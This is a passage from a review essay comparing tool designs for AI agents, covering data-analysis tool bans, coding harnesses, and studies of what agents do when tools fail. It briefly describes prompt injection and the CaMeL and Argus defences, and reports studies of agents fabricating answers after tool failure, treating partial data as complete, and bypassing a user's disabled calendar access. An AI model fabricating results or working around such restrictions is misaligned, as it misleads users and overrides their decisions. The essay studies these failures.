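10. Get the 90th percentile of agricultural use.
11. Get the 10th percentile of industrial use.
12. Divide the first percentile by the second.
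13. Report the answer.

A short Python program could do the same job and pass each result to the next line automatically. With the tools, the model has to copy every number and file name into the next call. If it used the original file by mistake at step 7, it would analyze the uncleaned data and still get a plausible answer.

### What the ban on code cost

K and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, first with Python and then with the tools. The table shows six of the models and the share of questions each answered correctly.

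| Model | Easy, code | Easy, tools | Hard, code | Hard, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 97.5% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 67.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.5% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.5% | 92.4% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| ToolACE-8B | 90.9% | 40.9% | 56.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.4% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 7.5% |

The ban lowered the score of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, by only 1.5 points on easy questions but by 24.4 on hard ones. Special training in tool calling didn't prevent the loss. ToolACE-8B had such training and still answered hardly any hard questions.

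The way the researchers chose the questions favours code. Five models wrote a program for each candidate question, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if at least four programs gave a valid answer and all the valid answers agreed. This removed nearly half of the 2,260 hard candidates, probably including many that code tends to get wrong. The models also saw five sample rows when they wrote code but none when they used the tools. However, they had only one attempt at the code but up to 40 turns with the tools on a hard question.

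### How much the tools could do

A model would also fail if the question couldn't be answered with the 100 tools. To estimate how often this happened, K and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B a correct Python solution and five sample rows as hints, but still made them answer with the tools. For 85.1% of the hard questions, at least one of the two models got the right answer.

The tools could therefore answer at least 85.1% of the hard questions. Without hints, gpt-oss-120b solved 69.6%, so it missed at least 15.5% of the hard questions even though the tools could answer them. Gaps in what the tools can do explain at most about half of its failures.

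Even with a correct program to follow, gpt-oss-120b solved only 74.9%, a gain of 5.3 points. So planning was probably a smaller problem than carrying out the plan with these tools. The small gain also suggests that the missing sample rows explain little of the 24.4-point gap between code and tools.

### Errors that add up over a long chain

On hard questions, gpt-oss-120b made about 16 tool calls on average. If errors are independent and final, as in the earlier six-call example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes all 16 with probability

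0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72.

The same model would complete a three-step chain 94% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a model can complete at a given overall success rate. If p is the success rate per step, the chance of finishing falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It falls to one half after 34 steps at 98% per step, and after 69 steps at 99%.

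| Success per step | 3 steps | 16 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 44% | 13% |
| 98% | 94% | 72% | 45% |
| 99% | 97% | 85% | 67% |
| 99.6% | 99% | 94% | 85% |

To match its 94% score with code, gpt-oss-120b would need about 99.6% per step.

Sinha and colleagues also showed that long chains are difficult even when a model has nothing to plan. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

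The models also became less accurate over successive turns, partly because of their own earlier errors. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the earlier turns, later answers got worse. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it, so gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, should be less affected.

### How the hard runs ended

The calculation gives a score close to the real one but doesn't accurately describe how the runs failed. In the hard test, gpt-oss-120b reported an answer in 76.0% of runs, gave up in 9.0% and reached the turn limit in 15.0%. If all its correct answers were among those it reported, about 6% of runs ended with a wrong reported answer, which is about the same as its failure rate with code. Most of the extra failures were therefore runs that never produced an answer, although the tools may have been unable to answer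 some of those questions.

The model also recovered from many mistakes. About 1.4 of its 16 calls per question returned an error or named a tool that didn't exist. If every call had been equally likely to fail and any failure had ended the run, the model would have finished only about 23% of the questions. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with real software, found no significant link between how often a model's calls failed and how many tasks it completed. Error messages may help a model by showing it how a tool works.

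Some small obstacles lower scores by more than the extra steps can explain. K and colleagues slightly changed the column names in the hard questions, for example from `patient_age` to "patient age". A model needs only one or two more calls to look up the right name. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, two extra steps would lower a score of 69.6% by less than three points, but gpt-oss-120b's score fell by 8.6 points.

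The same model can manage much longer chains when the procedure is fixed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had it compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code. This took 196 calls, most of them in a loop that repeats 64 times, and the model had to copy exact numbers from one call to the next. If it got each call right 98% of the time, it would complete the whole chain correctly only 2% of the time. With one provider, it was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per call.

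Another 71 sessions with that provider produced no answer, although the researchers stopped some of them during development. Success also depended on the harness keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the context window. A success rate per step therefore applies to a specific combination of model, harness and kind of task.

### Narrow tools without long chains

InData's tools are narrow and also require many steps, so its main result can't show which of these does more harm. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, separated the two in a test with Joern, a program that searches source code for things like security flaws. Models answered 20 questions in three ways:

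- They wrote queries freely in Joern's own language.
- They filled in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software turned it into a query.
- They called five search tools step by step.

Qwen 2.5 72B answered 43.3% of questions correctly with free queries, 58.3% with the form and 25.0% with the step-by-step tools. The form, which allowed the least freedom, did best, as the restricted query layer did in dbt Labs' test. The step-by-step agent did worst, although one of its tools could run any query.

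This suggests that the long chain did more harm than the narrow interface, but the test was small and used older models. Narasimhan also made sure the form could express all 20 questions, so it lost no coverage. The step-by-step agent may have lost some marks because its prose answers were scored against Joern's raw output.

Patel and colleagues also found that programmatic tool calling beat separate calls by 18.8 points on chains of at least 12 calls but had no advantage on short ones. However, the test had only 52 tasks, and the tools were stand-ins, so the model had to supply intermediate results from its own knowledge.

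K and colleagues deliberately kept their tools small to test long chains. A company could use larger ones. For example, a single tool for removing outliers could replace steps 2 to 6 of the water question and shorten the chain from 13 calls to 9. If each call succeeds 98% of the time, the chain's success rate would rise from 77% to 83%.

### Giving each model only the tools it needs

In a second experiment, K and colleagues used only questions that gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-Next-80B had already solved with hints. For each question, they limited other runs to the tools used in that solution, instead of providing all 100.

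| Model | Easy, all tools | Easy, needed tools only | Hard, all tools | Hard, needed tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | 92.0% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.5% | 90.1% | 77.7% | 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.3% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.7% | 87.6% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| xLAM-3B | 46.1% | 56.0% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| xLAM-1B | 11.1% | 42.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

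The small xLAM models improved on easy questions, and xLAM-1B nearly quadrupled its score. This fits Heiner's argument that a less reliable decision-maker should have fewer actions. The short list also made the prompt much shorter, which may explain part of the gain. On hard questions, both models still failed almost every time.

All four larger models did worse on easy questions with the short list. The score for gpt-oss-120b fell by 6.3 points, or about 30 of 477 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. Like MCPVerse's Oracle mode, the short list guaranteed only one route to the answer, which a model had found while able to see a correct program.

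The larger models also had an advantage in this test, because two of them had determined which questions and tools it used. The small models might have done better with tools that suited the way they solve problems. Comparing each model with itself is therefore safer than comparing large models with small ones.

In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects when they added five unneeded tools to the ones a mathematics problem required. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.8% for Claude 4.6 and from 57.9% to 55.3% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 stayed at 99.2%, but it called a tool on only about one problem in 20, so its result is weak evidence of how well it chooses tools. Accuracy fell more clearly as problems required more steps that depended on earlier ones, even when all the necessary tools were available.

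### What the restriction bought

The ban on code gives K and colleagues' design its clearest safety benefit. The tools can read the original data but can't change it, and the model can't write a program that sends records elsewhere. This benefit depends on the tools being correct, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them. The researchers checked the tools for consistency and for leaks of individual records, but say that humans should ideally write such tools.

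Replacing code with tools improves privacy less than it seems to. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) points out that a model that writes SQL usually needs only the schema, so most of the data already stays out of its context. The InData tools return file names instead of tables and cut error messages to 500 characters, and the researchers removed tools that returned individual rows. But a model could still use `filter_rows` to isolate one patient and `get_mean` to read that patient's values one column at a time.

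An agent can also combine averages to reveal one person's data. If ten employees earn $50,000 on average and nine of them earn $49,000 on average, the tenth earns $59,000. K and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries can leak information, and they recommend running an open model locally when data is highly confidential.

*ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Bayer that can write its own SQL. Bayer protects patient data without banning queries. Each query runs with the permissions of the person asking, the system logs it, and the patient records contain no names or other identifying details.

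Ziletti and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed its specialised tools for turning questions into SQL. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to write the SQL itself, its accuracy changed by −2 to +9 points across four comparisons. It made 1.5 to 2.1 times as many calls but finished sooner. The score measured only whether the agent avoided one known error per question, so it doesn't show that the whole analysis was right. Still, the result suggests a strong model can handle a broad query tool, and that a company can limit access to the data separately.

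### The cost of fixing the plan in advance

Data can also contain malicious instructions, such as a hidden sentence in a document telling an agent to email the customer list to an attacker. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, prevents such text from adding new actions to a task. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program containing all the tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools.

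*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using teams in which one agent passes work to others. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. The paper's extension, multi-CaMeL, also controls what agents pass to each other, and it lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average.

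Most of the failures happened because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a search for a machine's records shows that the agent also needs to check another sensor, an ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. InData's agents have a narrower set of tools but can still change their plan after every result.

A defence can also block individual actions without restricting the rest of the plan. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which usually stops only the offending process or network connection. The agent sees that the action failed and can try another way. Argus lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across four models. The tasks and models differed from those in the CaMeL test, so the two results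 aren't directly comparable.

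## Coding agents: purpose-built tools against a command line

K and colleagues could ban code because their questions only called for calculations on tables. A coding agent has to run code, so its builder chooses instead between giving it only a command line and adding special tools for finding, reading and editing files. In most tests of this choice, the agent keeps a command line either way. Removing the special tools then shortens its list of tools but makes hardly any result impossible, so the breadth of what it can do can't explain much of the difference in performance. The usual advice on this choice has reversed since 2024.

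### What special tools did for GPT-4 Turbo

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The agent has to change a project's code so that its tests pass.

With a plain Linux command line, GPT-4 Turbo struggled with basic jobs. To change several lines, it either rewrote the whole file or used `sed`, a terse text-replacement command, and neither method showed it the result. A broad search could return many irrelevant lines. SWE-agent therefore added its own commands:

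- `open` shows 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers, and the agent can scroll or jump to a line.
- Three search commands list up to 50 matches. If there are more, they return none and ask for a narrower search.
- `edit` replaces a range of lines and shows the new version. A linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, examines each edit, and SWE-agent discards edits that introduce serious errors.

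SWE-agent solved 18.0% of a 300-task subset, 7.0 points more than a command-line agent when both had a worked example in their instructions. The gap was 9.0 points when neither had one. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 10.7 points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with an example to the command-line agent without one.

They also changed one part of SWE-agent at a time.

| Version | Tasks solved |
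|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| Plain command line, with a worked example | 11.0% |

Without `edit`, SWE-agent did no better than the plain command line, so the other commands helped little by themselves. The error check helped because GPT-4 Turbo often failed to recover from a bad edit. On the full benchmark, about half of its runs included at least one failed edit. Its attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure.

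The agent solved fewer tasks with a badly designed search tool than with no search commands at all. The tool showed results one at a time, as many text editors do, and the agent tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window.

SWE-agent kept the ordinary command line, so it had more tools than the agent it beat. Its success supports shaping tools to the task, but not offering fewer of them.

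### The return to the command line

A year later, the team behind SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a command line. *Nano SWE Agent*, the project's own description, reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose tasks people have checked for fairness. The developers write that more capable models no longer need much of what SWE-agent provided, and they now recommend the smaller agent as the default.

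Better models probably account for most of the rise from 18% to 74%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 18% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74%, on different sets of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's score shows that a strong model can do well without special tools, but not whether it would do better with them.

SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models because it gives every model the same plain interface. The benchmark's maintainers warn that scores from the agent's first and second versions may not be comparable. The first version extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, while the second uses the model's tool-calling format. The way a model calls a tool may therefore affect its score, even when it has only one tool.

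Bloop, a company that modernises old software, tried adding tools while keeping the model the same. Netsch (2025), in *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet made heavy use of a debugger and of a tool for consulting other models, but solved no more tasks with either, though he gives no scores for the versions with extra tools. Bloop kept only a command line and a text-replacement editor, both of which Anthropic had trained the model to use, and solved 71.1% of the tasks. Its agent took fewer than 19 steps per task, compared with more than 40 for others, mainly because Bloop reminded the model to make several calls at once rather than because the tool list was short.

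*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026) reports that an agent rebuilt in September 2026 with just a command line and an image viewer did as well as or better than a version with file tools. The article gives no scores. Only months earlier, its author had recommended separate file tools because a careless shell command could flood the context window or corrupt a file.

One of its examples suggests why the file tools mattered less. To rename a variable across four files, the agent wrote a Python script that first counted every passage it meant to replace. If any count was wrong, the script stopped before changing anything. The model had written for itself the kind of check that SWE-agent builds into `edit`. Although the model saw fewer tools, the harness took over other protections, shortening long output and controlling access to files, the network and destructive commands.

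### Four models with and without file tools

These accounts don't directly compare the same recent models with and without the tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, published in September 2026, does. Its full tool set has a command line and seven other tools, which read, write, edit, list, find and search files and fetch web pages. The command-line version keeps the command line but removes those seven. Both versions also have a planning tool and a tool for recalling old output.

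The researchers tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). They used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs carried out from start to finish on a command line. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench, full set | SWE-bench, command line | Terminal-Bench, full set | Terminal-Bench, command line |
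|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The seven tools raised the smallest model's scores by 15.0 points on SWE-bench and 10.1 on Terminal-Bench. The largest Nemotron scored higher without them, by 3.6 and 5.6 points, and its costs fell by 53% and 30%. The middle one scored slightly higher with the tools, but neither difference was statistically significant.

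Each setting ran only once per task, so the 550B model's lead of five tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench could be chance, as could Mistral's lead of six. The 30B model's losses were significant on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the 550B model's gain and Mistral's loss were also significant.

With only a command line, the 550B model did more in each step. It made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench, and its largest edit in a typical task grew from 18 lines to 54. It re-edited files 1.5 times per task, down from 4.6.

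A model that always chose the best tools would have worked this way even with the full set, which still included the command line. The file tools may have led the 550B model to take smaller steps, but the researchers' instructions also encouraged it to use them. For example, the full set's description of the command line recommended the special tools for reading and searching files. The model may therefore have lost some efficiency by following instructions. Testing it with all the tools but neutral instructions would show how much of the loss came from the instructions.

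### A small model that called missing tools

The 30B model failed mainly because it kept calling tools, as it had learned to do in training, even though the harness offered only a command line. For instance, it might call `read_file` instead of running `cat`, the command that prints a file. The harness had no `read_file` tool, so the call did nothing. Badly written commands had little to do with the failure.

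On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the model's command-line runs ended after calls of this kind, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. On SWE-bench, 75.4% of its runs ended before it edited any code, compared with 27.8% with the full set of tools.

This habit could explain most of the loss on Terminal-Bench. If none of the runs that ended this way succeeded, the model completed three of the remaining 30 tasks, or 10%. That isn't far below its 13.5% with all the tools, although those 30 tasks may have been easier than the rest.

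The smallest models in the InData test did better on easy questions with a shorter tool list, but that list kept the tools they needed. Here the restriction removed the file tools, which were the actions the 30B model knew best. A command line can do everything those tools did, but the model couldn't use it that way.

### Mistral's opposite results

Model size alone doesn't predict which models benefit from file tools. Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored higher on SWE-bench than the 550B Nemotron when both had the full set of tools, but its score fell 23.2 points when it had only a command line. About a third of its command-line runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% with the full set. It never found the right file in 41.4% of its failures, up from 16.0%.

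On Terminal-Bench, the same model scored 6.7 points higher without the file tools. The researchers attribute the reversal to which tools Mistral chose when it had the full set. It used the command line for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40.4% on SWE-bench, so the restriction removed tools that it relied on for SWE-bench but seldom used on Terminal-Bench.

Two benchmarks and one model are weak evidence for a general rule, but a builder can easily collect the same figures before removing any tools, by offering both kinds and counting which ones the model uses.

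### Other changes to the harness

Removing the file tools also removed their automatic error checks. In the 2024 study, a similar check raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by three points, so the checks may explain part of the 30B model's gain with the full set of tools.

The study also found that removing the planning tool and its reminders lowered the 30B model's SWE-bench score from 25.2% to 13.6%, because most of its runs then ended without an edit. The 550B and Mistral models scored 2.0 and 0.4 points higher without planning, but cost 42% and 48% more to run because they repeatedly checked finished work, which the plan had prevented. A builder who looked only at the success rates of strong models would remove a tool that saves a lot of money.

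The second helper let a model recall old output that the harness had removed from its context window. Models hardly ever used it. Across 32 comparisons, adding it lowered the success rate by an average of only 0.4 points.

### Claude Code and Codex with a single tool

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, gave each agent three tool sets:

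- its usual tools, including a command line;
- a command line and tools for browsing files, but none for editing them;
- a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands and keeps variables in memory between calls.

All three sets let the agents run any code. There were 100 tasks from SWE-bench and 93 computational tasks that the researchers wrote, such as processing data or solving numerical problems. The agents attempted each task three times with each set.

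The next table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Tasks | Agent | Cheaper alternative | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | Command line and browsing | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | Command line and browsing | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | Usual tools | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
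| SWE-bench | Codex | Usual tools | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

Only the reductions of 24.6% and 19.9% are statistically significant. Pass rates stayed within three points of each other across all the tool sets.

These savings must come from how `execute_code` works, not from dropping special tools. With Codex on SWE-bench, the set with a command line and no editing tool cost 4.8% more than the usual tools, while `execute_code`, which also left out the editing tool, cost 19.9% less.

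Codex took about 18 turns per task with either its usual tools or `execute_code`, but `execute_code` reduced its tool calls from 22.9 to 17.1 per task because one script could do several jobs. Its scripts also printed less unwanted text. The 99th percentile of output length fell from the limit of about 40,000 characters with the usual tools to under 17,000 with `execute_code`.

On SWE-bench, Claude Code had to write a Python script around each edit when it changed a file with `execute_code`, and it produced 39.9% more output tokens. The penalty grew with the size of the change. But on the 49 tasks it usually solved with every tool set, total cost differed by only 4.1%. Much of the extra cost came from tasks it failed or solved inconsistently.

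The Codex results depend on the model following instructions. Codex has no setting that disables its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues told the model not to use it. In the runs they checked, the model still used it seven times with the command line and four times with `execute_code`, compared with 344 times when the tool was allowed. These uses are probably too rare to change the result.

### Reconciling the two studies

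The Rochester study found almost no effect on success, while the harness study found losses of up to 23 points. Much of the difference comes from the models tested. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are good at writing commands. The large losses came from the 30B Nemotron, which called tools it didn't have, and from Mistral, which relied on file tools for SWE-bench.

The fairer comparison is with the 550B Nemotron, whose SWE-bench score changed by 3.6 points. With 100 tasks, the Rochester study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Its equal pass rates are good evidence that strong models don't depend on special file tools, but they don't rule out a small gain or loss.

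The cost results also conflict less than they appear to. The 550B model made about 98 calls per SWE-bench task with the full tool set and 67 with the command line. Codex made only 23 with its usual tools, so it had far fewer unnecessary calls to cut. The usual tools in Claude Code and Codex also come from the companies that trained the models, whereas the Nemotron and Mistral models worked in a harness that was new to them.

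In the office tasks, the command line did better partly because the specialised tools couldn't run code. Every tool set in these two coding studies could run code and so do the same things, which leaves differences in the model's skill with each format and in the instructions that come with it.

### Tools a model knows from training

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes the same dependence on training at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing patches, which list the lines to remove and add, while Anthropic trains its models to specify a passage and its replacement. Both companies' models can use either format, but they use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. Heule and Katz don't report how many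 more tokens or mistakes result from the unfamiliar format.

Cursor also had to deal with models calling tools they didn't have. When a user switches models halfway through a conversation, the new model may imitate the previous model's tool calls in the history, so Cursor instructs it to use only the tools in its current list. In late 2024, Cursor also showed the agent code errors after every edit, expanded file requests that were too short, and limited the number of calls per turn. It has since removed most of these protections because newer models don't need them.

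But more capable models don't always adapt better to unfamiliar tools. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) investigated errors in the minimal coding agent Pi, whose editing tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as `requireUnique`, so Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models didn't do this. In the calls Ronacher inspected, the replacement text was correct.

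His best guess is that Anthropic now trains its models with Claude Code or something close to it. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler format, and its harness silently discards unknown fields. If training works the same way, a model that invents a field can still complete the task and receive its reward, so training doesn't discourage the error. The model may then treat Pi's tool as if it had an optional extra field and make up a name for it.

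Ronacher can't check this, because neither the training nor Claude Code's source code is public. The errors also depended heavily on the conversation. A fresh request to edit a file never produced them, but when he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Anthropic's strict mode removed the errors in his tests. It appears to work like the action masks in game-playing agents, by stopping the model from writing fields that the tool doesn't define.

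A tool already familiar to the model may therefore be worth keeping even when the command line could replace it. Bloop's final agent had both a command line and the editor already familiar to Claude.

### GitHub's code reviewer

The same tools can also work well in one agent and badly in another. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes an agent that reviews proposed code changes, separate from the Copilot agent whose tool list GitHub shortened. GitHub replaced the review agent's own tools for listing, searching and reading files with three that other Copilot agents share: `glob` finds files by name, `grep` searches their text, and `view` reads them. The engineers expected an improvement, but in tests the agent cost more and caught fewer problems.

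The old tools returned extra lines around each match, which suited earlier models because they made few calls and often failed to look for context themselves. The new tools came with instructions for a general coding assistant, which may need to understand a whole project before changing it. The reviewing agent followed those instructions. It searched widely, guessed at file paths, read long passages and then searched for whatever those passages mentioned, and all of that text stayed in its context window.

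GitHub kept the tools and rewrote the instructions to follow how a person reviews a change. The agent now starts from the changed lines and forms a specific question. It uses `glob` and `grep` to find the few places that could contain the answer, and only then reads them with `view`. For example, if a change affects a function that checks user permissions, the agent should look for code that relies on the old behaviour, without reading every file that calls the function. If it gets a path wrong, it should search for the file instead of guessing again.

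With these instructions, the average review cost about 20% less in production than in the control group, and GitHub found no loss of quality serious enough to stop the release. The agent made about as many tool calls as before, but more of them returned something relevant. GitHub tried similarly focused instructions in Copilot's command-line version but saw no comparable gain, probably because that agent's tasks vary more and often have no changed lines to start from.

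GitHub gives no figures for the first, unsuccessful test. It also doesn't report trying the new instructions with the old tools, so the instructions alone might have produced the whole saving. The harness study has a similar problem, because the 550B model received different instructions whenever its file tools were removed.

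## What agents do when the tool they need is missing or fails

A coding agent that loses its file tools can still open files from the command line. Many other agents have no such fallback when a tool breaks or a builder omits it. The success formula counts every such case as a failure, but the harm from over-restriction depends partly on what the agent does once it is stuck. Inventing an answer is much worse than admitting it couldn't find one, because the user may act on the invented answer instead of looking elsewhere.

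### Six responses to a blocked request

Suppose someone asks an office assistant when Friday's team lunch starts, and the assistant can't open the calendar. It could respond in six ways:

- Report the problem: "I couldn't open the calendar, so I don't know when lunch starts."
- Ask for help, for example by asking whether the user has the invitation.
- Give up, ending the run with no answer and no explanation.
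- Try another legitimate route, such as looking for the invitation in the user's email, which it has permission to read.
- Fabricate an answer, such as "Lunch starts at 12:30."
- Work around a restriction, for example by using a colleague's account to open a calendar that the organiser keeps private.

Whether a workaround is legitimate depends on why the tool is unavailable. If the calendar server is down, it is sensible for the agent to search the user's email for appointments. But if the user turned off calendar access because they don't want the agent to see their appointments, the same search gets around that decision.

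### An unusable result and no other route

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does when it has no way to get the answer. Their benchmark has 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of fictional company data, such as bank balances, stock levels and flight times. The harness makes the model call its only tool, which returns the same unusable result on every try. In two of the eight failure types, the tool returns an error status, and in the other six it returns a success status with nothing the model can use.

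The main model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned. On the 688 questions within the tool's stated purpose, 97 responses (14.1%) were dishonest. Of these, 96 were fabrications and one was a refusal with a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to account balances when the tool exists to look them up.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
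|---|---|
| A "[REDACTED]" placeholder | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error, with error status | 0% |
| Timeout, with error status | 0% |

The model was honest every time the tool signalled its failure, but it was dishonest 18.8% of the time on average when it had to detect the failure itself.

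About 40% of the dishonest responses contain redacted values, and some of these may have done little harm. A user would immediately notice a response like "The balance is [REDACTED]", but not an invented balance. Sethi and colleagues count both as fabrications and combine them in the published rates.

The dishonest share also depended on the instructions, falling to 10.2% without the sentence about relying on the tool's value. With the standard prompts of three popular agent-building frameworks, it ranged from 12.1% to 24.7%, though two of those tests used a slightly different procedure. None of the nine frameworks Sethi and colleagues examined includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails. Adding the sentence about the tool's value raised fabrication for three other models too, by 17.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b.

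### Partial data that looks complete

When a tool fails in real work, an agent can often get the answer another way. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, wrote 30 tasks using files, databases and a local web server, and gave each task a second route to the answer. They then made one tool fail. The table shows how each model's 525 runs ended.

| Model | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
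|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of its failures were confident wrong answers, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's.

Kaynar and colleagues call all of these wrong answers fabrications, using the word more broadly than Sethi does. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the actual $48,750. Every figure it used came from a tool, but it treated part of the data as the whole. The category can also include ordinary mistakes unrelated to the fault.

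When a tool returned partial results, agents gave confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs, more than with any other fault. When the computer refused permission to open a file, they did so in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported the failure in 78.1%. To check that the returned content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned.

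| What the tool returned | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

When a tool clearly refused a request, correct answers rose by 18.5 points, probably because agents that knew the data was unavailable looked for it elsewhere. The share of honest failures, in which agents admitted they could not answer, hardly changed. The effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4's wrong answers fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

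Agents rarely questioned partial or garbled data. In 91% of runs with such a fault, they repeated the call at most once. Written reasoning seems to help them notice problems. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

Real tools fail silently too. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) checked agent tools for 15 biological databases and confirmed 91 cases where a call seemed to succeed but information was missing or misleading. Most arose before the data reached the agent, 52 in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the software that turns those interfaces into tools. The agent usually reported obvious errors, such as a failed login, but often didn't mention that a list might be incomplete. The researchers tested problems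 they already suspected, so the 91 cases don't show how common silent failures are.

A harness that shortens long output to save tokens can create the same fault. SWE-agent's search commands avoided it by prompting the agent to narrow its search instead of cutting off a long list of results.

### Fabrication caused by the harness

Agents sometimes report a tool's result without having called the tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often this happened in 13 mostly older models using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

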